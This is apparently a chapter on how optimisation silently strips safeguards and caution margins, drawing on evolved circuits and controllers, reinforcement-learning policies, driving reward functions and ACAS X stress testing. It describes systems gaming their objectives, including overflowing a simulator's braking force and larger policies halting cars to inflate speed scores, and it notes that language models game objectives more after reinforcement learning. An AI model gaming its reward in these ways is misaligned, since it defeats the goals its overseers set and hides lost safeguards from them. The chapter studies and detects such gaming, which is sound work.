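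This can distort a comparison between versions. If training shifted the neuron's two values to 1 and −1, the neuron would carry the same information, but zero would now be neutral. The new version would look less sensitive to the neuron's removal although nothing relevant had changed. Replacing the activity with the midpoint of the two values, instead of zero, would avoid the problem. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues instead made a neuron fire at random while keeping its average firing rate the same. This removes the information in the neuron's signal but keeps the average input to the rest of the network normal.

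### Access and the number of combinations

Removing a neuron or a head requires access to the model's internals, and removing a term from the objective also requires the training code and enough computing power to retrain the model. Users of a released product usually have none of these, so they can remove only what they control, such as their own instructions, a document or a tool.

The number of combinations is a problem even with full access. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of working and disabled parts, which is 1,024 for 10 parts and about 10³⁰ for 100. Testing every pair is easier, since 100 parts make 4,950 pairs, but it misses larger groups of backups. In the yeast simulation, the number of fatal combinations grew as Deutscher and colleagues removed more genes at once. But they were a smaller share of possible combinations, so random search became less likely to find any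 given one.

Sampling can reduce the work. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) describes estimates for foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. But a sample that gives good averages may contain few of the combinations in which a particular backup matters. In the example with ten essential parts, only 1 random order in 132 shows what A can do.

An investigator who already knows which safeguard to study can use Gong and colleagues' method, which tests each of the other parts twice, once with the safeguard's known parts working and once with them disabled. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 282 tests plus two shared baselines, while testing every pair of those heads would take 9,870. But the method finds backups only for the parts the investigator chose to disable.

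### Injecting the fault a check is meant to catch

A part that does nothing in testing may act only in emergencies. The robot's sign reader changes a delivery only when the map is wrong, so in a simulation with a perfect map, removing it has no effect, however the engineer removes it.

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system handles it. To learn whether the sign reader protects against map errors, the engineer gives the robot a map that is wrong by one door and compares four cases:

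| | Sign reader on | Sign reader off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | Right room | Right room |
| Wrong map | Stops at the wrong door | Delivers to the wrong room |

The engineer can see what the sign reader does only when the robot has the wrong map. If the robot delivered to the wrong room even with the reader on, the check would be present but useless. If the robot still stopped with the reader off, another safeguard would be catching the error. To find that safeguard, the engineer could give the robot the same wrong map and remove other parts.

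Fault injection also helps people who cannot access the system's internals. They can give the old and new versions the same wrong map, a document with a missing page, or a tool that returns an error, and compare the results. If only the old version handles the fault, the test would show that the new version has lost that ability, but not which part is missing.

Designers can also inject faults during optimisation. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposes making fault tolerance part of the task, so that evolution favours systems that keep working when something breaks. Thompson bases the study on an evolved electronic controller for a real robot. For the hospital robot, some simulated deliveries would use a wrong map, and a delivery to the wrong room would count as a failure. Deleting the sign reader would then lower the score, so the tuning program would be more likely to keep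 it.

The protection extends only to faults like the injected ones. If every wrong map in training were off by one door, the simplest solution might be a controller that corrects for that error and still ignores the signs. Varying the faults makes this shortcut less likely. The engineer should also reserve some kinds of fault, such as a map of the wrong floor, for testing the finished controller.

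## Evidence from evolved controllers

A *controller* is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions. To evolve one, a researcher writes a fitness function, which scores candidates, and starts with a random population. A program scores every candidate, copies the better ones, makes small random changes (mutations) to the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Mutations can change any part of a controller, but selection removes only the ones that lower the score. If a robot has a habit that doesn't affect its score, and mutation has a 1% chance of breaking that habit in each generation, the chance that a line of descent still has it after 500 generations is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A behaviour is likely to last only if losing it would lower the score of the controller or its offspring.

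### A circuit that worked at the temperatures it had met

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip rather than in simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire, and the circuit could use 100 of them. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones against a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock or off-chip components. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat.

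The population contained 50 circuits, each described by 1,800 bits. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and compared the average output voltages for the two tones. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope from about generation 4,100, and Thompson analysed the best circuit of generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks.

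During evolution the chip stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, which left a margin for both tones. Changing the temperature moved these thresholds. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt bulb, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more.

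Someone buying a tone detector would expect it to work in a warm room without having to ask, because conventional designs do. Their designers use a clock and restrict how and when the parts can affect one another, so small changes in the speed of each part rarely matter. The evolved circuit could measure time only through the electrical properties of its own components, which change with temperature. It started from random bits, so evolution never removed a temperature margin from it, and the comparison here is with the circuit an engineer would have built. The score did not reflect the difference in temperature tolerance because every test took place at about the same temperature.

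To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If the fitness dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. Because cells stayed fixed while others were tested, two cells that backed each other up could not both be ruled out as unnecessary, as they would be if each were removed and restored in turn.

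A series of deletions can also pass every individual check and still do harm together. Some cells in one corner of the circuit had so little influence that holding any one of them constant made no measurable difference, but by the time the program had done this to them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson dealt with these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch occasional spikes.

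In Thompson's evolved circuit, 32 cells affected performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit less reliable. One cell's output was connected to nothing, and holding that cell constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who used the wiring diagram to find and delete the disconnected cells, as a compiler deletes dead stores, would have broken the circuit.

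The circuit also depended on the part of the chip where it had evolved. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original location, its best circuit also got worse, but another member again worked perfectly. A team that keeps the whole final population, not only the winner, may therefore already have a version that works under changed conditions.

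Thompson planned to build the missing margin into the objective by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its ability to work on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He was not certain the plan would work, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. He continued this work in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

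### Varying whatever a controller must not rely on

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, developed a similar idea into a method for evolving robot controllers in simulation. Every simulation leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong, and a controller that depends on those errors will probably fail on a real robot. In a *minimal simulation*, the designer

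1. models only the few features of the world that the behaviour needs,
2. varies everything else at random from trial to trial, so that no controller can score reliably by using it, and
3. varies the modelled features slightly too, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The variation has to come between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is always present. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise to every trial, and some controllers evolved to use it. These controllers scored well in simulation but failed badly on the real robot.

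Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a round robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. The simulation replaced the junction with two separate corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it into the middle of the second, facing the wall. A real robot would have had an opening behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall useless, setting them high in some trials, low in others and at random in the rest. The width and length of the corridors, the starting angle, the length of the lit section and the exact response of the wheels and sensors also changed from trial to trial.

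Good controllers evolved within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation. The same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then loaded one typical network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in corridors of three widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm. Sixty successes in a row put the failure rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. In a second set of experiments, controllers evolved to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer a larger robot towards the triangle. These also worked robustly on the real robot in very noisy conditions.

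The Khepera experiment had no comparison group of controllers evolved in the same simulation without the variation, so it doesn't show how much the variation contributed. The earlier failures with constant noise suggest that the variation mattered.

Random variation can also test a finished controller. If the controller's score drops when one feature varies, it was relying on that feature. This test overlaps with fault injection, such as giving the hospital robot a wrong map, but Jakobi's method also varies ordinary features, such as the width of a corridor.

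Somebody still has to think of the feature, and Jakobi warns that the accidental regularities in a simulation can be subtle and hard to spot. Evolution can also cope with only so much variation, and beyond that limit no reliable controller will evolve.

### Missing properties that people happened to notice

Researchers who evolve programs and designs have long exchanged stories about results that scored well but lacked something everyone had taken for granted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects such stories from the people involved. Many are about loopholes, such as GenProg "repairing" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. In the following five stories, the main problem was a missing property.

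| Evolved system | Missing property | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| A set of lenses that scored twice as well as designs thought to be optimal | A practical size | One lens was over 20 metres thick |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Space between the atoms | All the atoms were at the same point |
| A map of underground rock inferred from the echoes of explosions | Realistic geology | An expert saw chaotic piles of rock and rejected them |
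| Software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier | Gentle braking | Nearly perfect scores appeared suspiciously early |
| Networks meant to learn which foods are poisonous | Any use of the food's appearance | The best networks had almost no connections |

The braking software applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The food networks relied on the order of the trials, which always alternated between food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing its last result. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order, which is Jakobi's remedy applied after the fact. In the carbon problem, the physicists changed their energy model to keep the atoms apart, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

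In another of the stories, evolution hid a loss it had not caused. Researchers were evolving networks to make a simulated robot arm reach for targets, but a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The researchers became suspicious because evolution was taking five times as long as before, and they found the fault by watching the arm move. Recording how long each tuning run takes to reach a given score could expose similar losses.

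People noticed the problem in these cases because they looked at the result itself, or because the score was too good or had taken an unusual amount of time to reach, but never because the score fell.

These stories cannot show how often such losses happen. Lehman and colleagues invited submissions through mailing lists, received 90, and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors could submit only what they had noticed, and they had reason to choose their most surprising cases. The collection also exaggerates some details. It describes Thompson's circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, whereas Thompson measured perfect performance over a 10-degree range and occasional errors outside it.

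### An ability that disappeared within 100 generations

In *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller*, Togelius measured a loss directly by comparing two checkpoints. A simulated robot had to approach whichever of two lights an input signal indicated. After 100 generations in an empty world, the evolved controllers did this well. Togelius then added obstacles and continued evolution for another 100 generations. Scores fell sharply and stayed low, and the robots did not learn to avoid the obstacles.

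When Togelius put controllers from generation 199 back into the empty world, they performed much worse than those from generation 99 and had also lost the ability to follow the right light. Scores in the new world could not have shown this, because they were already low and a robot stuck behind an obstacle scores badly whether or not it can follow a light.

Togelius says the loss was probably due to genetic drift in the absence of selection pressure. The scoring may have made drift more likely. Each controller's fitness was its worst result in five trials, so one that found the light four times and got stuck once could score no better than one that never found it. Selection may also have acted against the ability. If driving straight at the light made a robot more likely to hit an obstacle and stop, controllers that followed lights less well might have scored slightly higher.

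Two experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, a researcher would continue evolution from generation 99 for 100 generations, keeping the mutation rate the same but choosing parents at random. If the ability faded as quickly as in the original runs, drift alone could explain the loss. If it faded more slowly, selection was probably acting against it. The second is the same test as for the hospital robot's pause. The researcher would restore the lost ability to a controller from generation 199 and check whether its score among the obstacles dropped.

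Togelius prevented the loss by giving each task its own small network. Once the light-following network worked, he froze it so that mutation could no longer change it, and added a second network for avoiding obstacles. Reasonable obstacle avoidance evolved within a few generations. A third network then learned from feedback which light was the right one. Later he unfroze all three and evolved them together for 100 more generations. Average fitness dipped slightly at first, then held steady. The score now depended on all three abilities, and the controllers were good enough that a decline in any one ability would lower the score and be selected against. Freezing can therefore preserve a behaviour while selection on the score would not.

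### When evolution adds backups and when it strips them

*Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits* (Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami, 2018) reports a different finding from the results so far, which suggest that evolution discards whatever doesn't contribute to the score. The researchers evolved 100 separate populations of small networks to detect motion. Each network received signals from two neighbouring light sensors at two moments, which gave 16 possible patterns, and had to classify each as movement one way, movement the other way, or no movement. After 10,000 generations, 75 of the 100 populations had produced a network that classified all 16 correctly.

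The researchers then removed the logic gates from these 75 networks one at a time. Each network had between two and ten essential gates, whose removal lowered fitness, with an average of 4.82. Even more gates made no difference when removed. As with the hospital robot's two checks, this result alone cannot show whether such a gate was a backup or did nothing.

To find out why the extra gates were there, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues hand-wrote a simple motion detector that already had the highest possible score. They evolved 100 populations from it, and the networks became more complex even though their scores could not improve. They measured each network's fragility by removing each gate in turn and adding up the losses of fitness. Adding a useless gate doesn't change this total, but adding a backup for an essential gate lowers it. The evolved networks were generally less fragile than their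 hand-written ancestor, which suggests that some of the new gates were backups. Some networks became more fragile, however, so selection for backups doesn't fully explain the extra gates.

A backup gate can spread even when it adds nothing to a network's own score, because it protects the network's offspring from harmful mutations. Suppose a network has five essential gates and mutation breaks each one in 2% of copies. Without backups, 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of its offspring work. If each gate has a backup that breaks independently at the same rate, a function is lost only when both break, which happens in 0.04% of copies, and about 99.8% of the offspring work. The network with backups leaves about 10% more working offspring in each generation. If mutation broke each gate in only 2 of every 100,000 copies, the advantage would be about 0.01%, and chance would easily outweigh it.

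The disadvantage of carrying the backups matters just as much. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues point out that their networks had no penalty for size and a very high mutation rate, and they expect that a size penalty or a lower mutation rate would produce simpler networks. In the example above, backups would stop spreading if carrying them reduced a network's chances of reproducing by more than about 10%.

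In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami hand-coded a network that grew from a single cell and computed a simple logical function. When they removed half of its tissue, including the original cell, it grew back and worked again, though they had neither programmed this self-repair nor selected for it. They then evolved the network to compute the function twice, with a slight preference for short genomes and few neurons. In one successful run, evolution completely replaced the hand-written program with a shorter and more efficient one. The other successful run produced a network so complicated that Hampton and Adami could not work out how it functioned, so a slight penalty for size doesn't guarantee a simple result.

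The hand-written ancestor network could repair itself, an unplanned benefit that evolution might have removed when it rewrote the network's code. Hampton and Adami report that their evolved networks can also regrow after severe damage, although their detailed demonstration uses the ancestor. An implicit behaviour can therefore survive even when none of the code that first produced it remains, perhaps because it comes from the way these networks grow and not from any particular gene.

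Protection against mutation can also make a system smaller. Thompson notes that evolution under common conditions tends to favour circuits that mutations rarely harm, and suggests that this may be why so few cells mattered in the tone circuit. The circuit had a fixed grid of 100 cells, so the fewer it depended on, the more mutations would be harmless. The motion detectors could gain extra gates without penalty, so backups could protect them instead.

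In both cases the protection is against mutation, which may have little to do with the dangers people care about. The tone circuit may have been well protected against random changes to its 1,800 bits, but it still made mistakes in a warm room. An engineer who hopes that tuning will preserve a safeguard should therefore ask how much the safeguard lowers the score and whether tuning often breaks the part that the safeguard backs up. The sign check in the hospital's simulation took time and had nothing to protect.

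## Evidence from reinforcement learning policies and other optimised controllers

Evolution selects among many controllers, while reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy based on the rewards its actions bring. Engineers can also compute a controller from a table of penalties, as they did for a new aircraft collision-avoidance system. The loss of a margin of caution is easier to measure in these controllers than in most systems, because investigators can run the old and new policies through the same simulated situations as often as they like.

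### A path along the edge of a cliff

The cliff-walking task, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is small enough to check by hand. The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* describes it as a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move scores −1, but a step onto the cliff scores −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

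The shortest route goes up one square, along the row beside the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 1 + 11 + 1 = 13 moves. A route along the row farthest from the cliff takes 3 + 11 + 3 = 17 moves. In a noise-free evaluation, the shortest route scores higher (−13 against −17), even though it leaves no margin for error.

Now suppose that 10% of moves are random, with all four directions equally likely. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. Its chance of crossing safely is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so it falls in about 22% of attempts. It starts again after each fall, so it falls an average of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.29, times before reaching the goal. Each fall subtracts 100 points, so falls lower the average score by about 29 points.

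| | Edge path | Far path |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 13 | 17 |
| Distance from the cliff | 1 row | 3 rows |
| Score with no random moves | −13 | −17 |
| Falls per crossing, 10% random moves | about 22% | close to 0 |
| Approximate score, 10% random moves | −42 | −17 |

These figures leave out detours and the small risk of stepping sideways off the starting square, which both routes share. By the same approximation, the far path scores higher when more than about 1.6% of moves are random.

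The path along the middle row takes 15 moves. One random step down from it puts the agent beside the cliff, and if the agent steps straight back up, it falls in fewer than 1% of crossings. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first extra row between the agent and the cliff.

### Why two learning methods choose different paths

Q-learning and SARSA are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in square s. After each move, they shift the estimate towards a target, made up of the reward r just received and the estimated value of continuing from the next square, s′:

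- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
- SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent is about to move right, onto a square beside the cliff that is six moves from the goal. From there, another move right leads to a total of −6, a move up or left to −8, and a step off the cliff to −113 (the fall plus 13 moves from the start). Q-learning assumes the best continuation, so it values the move at −1 − 6 = −7. SARSA's targets include the random moves, and with these values they average

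−1 + 0.925(−6) + 0.025(−8) + 0.025(−8) + 0.025(−113) ≈ −9.8.

SARSA therefore gives lower values to squares near the cliff, and with 10% random moves it learns a longer, safer route. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which would be best if the random moves stopped, but its agent sometimes falls during training and gets less reward than SARSA's.

SARSA keeps its margin only while training contains noise. If the random moves gradually fade out, both methods end up on the edge path. A team that trained with SARSA this way would see the score climb to −13 as the margin disappeared. If the team then used the policy on a robot with slipping wheels, it would need the margin again.

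A tester can detect the loss by recording the agent's distance from the cliff, even if the agent never falls, but the tester has to know that the cliff is the danger. The tester can also add random moves and measure how quickly the score drops as the share of random moves rises. This can reveal a danger nobody listed if these moves sometimes push the agent towards it and the result lowers the score.

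### Do rewards for driving pay for caution?

An investigator can also examine an objective before training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for reward functions published in self-driving car research, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely, and could estimate the total score of a whole drive for nine of those ten.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions it checked gave the crash a higher score. This can happen when a reward function gives points for progress. With 10 points per kilometre and a 30-point penalty for crashing, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 50 − 30 = 20, while a parked car scores zero.

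Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the share of drives that succeed, the two are equal when

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is the total score of a drive. Suppose the designer in the example raises the penalty to 1,050 points, so that a crash halfway scores −1,000 and a successful trip still scores 100. The break-even point is then ten successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 105 km. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

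None of the nine reward functions required a car to crash less often than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty can teach an untrained policy never to drive. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

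Rewarding cautious habits directly can also go wrong. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

These calculations apply to the objectives. A trained policy may drive more carefully than its reward requires, but further training may remove that extra care. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning. If so, the final agent may lose some of the caution that the teams saw during tuning.

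### Larger policies that stopped merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a more capable learner optimises the same flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. For each, they defined a "true" reward that the learner never saw.

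In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the training reward used average speed and did not require the cars to merge. Small neural networks merged their cars into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars before the merge. This raised average speed, because the cars already on the motorway far outnumbered those waiting to join, but it also raised average commuting time.

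As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly when the policy changed strategy, so the drop would have been hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. The flawed reward did not cause such a fall in the remaining four of the nine cases.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability by giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration. The training reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More infection testing had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. A team monitoring only the training reward would not have detected either loss.

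Checking that the two rewards usually agree would not have been enough. They were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where optimisation did harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple account of why this happens, in a theory of training from human preferences. It writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some irrelevant feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Take α = 0.6. An answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 earns 0.56, while a less acceptable one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.72. The reward gives more weight to acceptability, but optimisation still favours the worse answer.

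The policies studied in 2022 were small and specialised, but the language models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared also gamed their objectives more often after reinforcement learning.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The sudden changes led Pan and colleagues to create Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting harmful policies without seeing the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy as a reference and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

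The basic detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for each action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match. They then take either the mean or the range of these differences over the run.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

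| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
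| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on every task, and the samples are small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly.

A detector of this kind measures only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and an improved policy may differ as much as a harmful one. Averaging can also hide a brief change. If the hospital robot skips a one-second pause during a two-minute drive, the two policies may agree for more than 99% of the journey.

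### The collision-avoidance system that alerts later

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The older system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its replacement, ACAS X, uses a computer-optimised table. Rosenkrans (2014) explains in *ACAS X* that the system estimates the positions and movements of the aircraft every second, looks up the penalty for each possible instruction and picks the instruction with the lowest.

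Engineers choose the weights that set the penalties. In Rosenkrans's example, a near-collision has a weight of −1 and an alert −0.01. On those weights alone, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. This discourages alerts while a conflict is still unlikely, and so tends to delay them. The alert penalty has a good purpose, since more than 80% of TCAS alerts concern aircraft that are already safely separated. But delaying alerts reduces the time to react, which is a caution margin that some unusual encounters may need in full.

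In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for encounters in which a prototype of ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds.

1. The researchers set up two copies of a simulator that differ only in the collision-avoidance system. In one, both aircraft carry ACAS X, and in the other, both carry TCAS.
2. They draw the aircraft's starting positions and speeds from a statistical model of US air traffic.
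3. At each step, a search program gives both copies the same random seed, which determines how the pilots would fly without an alert. The pilots behave identically in the two copies until the systems give different instructions.
4. At the end, each copy reports whether there was a near-collision, how close the aircraft came, and how probable the pilots' movements were.
5. The search program combines these results into a score and uses it to choose which seeds to try next.

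A near-collision means that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Leaving out an extra penalty for a known and uninteresting kind of failure, the score is

[R if ACAS X fails, otherwise −d₁] − [R if TCAS fails, otherwise −d₂] + Σ(log p₁ + log p₂).

R is a fixed reward for a failure, d₁ and d₂ are the closest distances in the two copies, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each step. The distances guide the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss with ACAS X and a wide pass with TCAS score well. The last term favours more likely encounters.

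The researchers spent three hours of processor time searching each of 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best results from each. Of these 27,000 encounters, 28 contained a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and these 28 came from ten starting positions.

In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X issued its instruction to level off too late. With TCAS, both pilots were alerted earlier and the aircraft passed safely. Another encounter involved only turns, and TCAS again succeeded by alerting earlier. In a third, the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS gave no alert, and they missed each other. ACAS X gave an alert, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond, and its next instructions brought them back together.

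Lee and colleagues attributed some of these failures to ACAS X delaying alerts, which helps it avoid unnecessary ones. They judged all the scenarios to be rare in real operations. Their simulation assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, responding five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

### What the official comparisons found

The search deliberately looks for exceptions, so it cannot show which system is safer overall. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results from the US Federal Aviation Administration that can:

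| Simulated measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, set of 6 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, set of 75 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, set of 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed instructions | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

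ACAS X therefore reduced both near-collisions and alerts. Lee and colleagues also ran the search in the other direction and found 39 near-collisions, from 22 starting positions, that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. In several, TCAS told the pilots to cross in altitude and then reversed its instructions too late. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

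These results depend on how the simulated pilots behave. Simulations that also vary pilots' responses and add sensor errors often show a higher risk of near-collisions than conventional simulations, and the increase is consistently larger for ACAS X than for TCAS. One possible reason is that an optimised controller leaves less margin for behaviour outside the model used to tune it.

The large number of encounters was necessary because alerts are rare, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air-traffic research partnership, notes in its own assessment. Short training runs miss rare hazards for the same reason. Random sampling on this scale estimates an average well, but the average hides particular weaknesses that the differential search finds.

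Engineers deliberately penalised alerts in the objective and compared the new system with the old one before adopting it, so the late alerts are not a clear case of silent removal. But a team that looked only at the total number of near-collisions would have seen an improvement and missed the encounters where TCAS did better.

A differential search also misses failures that both systems share. In a separate test of ACAS X with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which all three received the same instruction and none gained any vertical separation. The cause was the way aircraft were coordinated in pairs, a problem the TCAS developers were also working to fix. A differential search would give such a case a low score if both systems failed.

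The hospital could use the same method on its robot. One simulator would run the tuned controller and the other the original, while the search varied how people walked. The search would probably soon find the case of a nurse coming round a blind corner, but only if the team had first added people to the simulation.

Since then, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues have used a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to search for failures in a version of ACAS X for small drones (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*). This algorithm performed significantly better than the earlier search algorithm. They tested only that version of ACAS X and did not compare it with another system.

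### Showing people where two policies disagree

The searches above need a definition of failure. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) instead shows people the situations in which two policies act differently and lets them judge the result. Its program runs one policy, the leader, and checks at every step which action the other would take. When the actions differ, the program lets the other policy continue on its own for several steps, records what happens, then goes back to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.

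This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. It scores a situation by putting both policies' estimates of how good it is on a common scale and adding them. It ranks a disagreement higher the more the scores differ between the situations the two policies reach afterwards. The viewer sees the top five as short videos showing both agents.

The researchers compared these videos with an existing method that shows each agent's most important moments separately. Two competent agents may act alike in those moments, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the first study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and chose the better player in each of three pairs. Those who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs, but were no more confident. With the existing method, some viewers thought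 the best player was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip.

In the second study, 45 people watched simulated cars on a motorway and judged which agent cared more about speed, lane position or keeping its distance. Participants judged one pair of agents significantly better with the disagreement videos, largely because the older method showed misleading clips of one agent. For the other pair, they did worse on one question with the disagreement videos, but not significantly. Those videos showed a car driving fast in an empty lane, which made it look less careful than it was, because it had been trained to keep its distance from other cars. A few clips can therefore misrepresent a caution margin, so a tester should also measure the distance the car keeps over many drives.

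The ranking also makes silent removal harder to detect. Amitai and Amir designed it to ignore disagreements that soon lead to the same place, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right. If the original hospital robot pauses at a blind corner and the tuned one does not, both will be in the same corridor a few steps later, a second apart. The pause may have no value in either policy's estimates, so this disagreement would probably rank near the bottom. An investigator could find it by also ranking disagreements by how often they occur, because the robots would disagree at every blind corner.

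## Measuring losses named in advance: abstention and self-checking in language models

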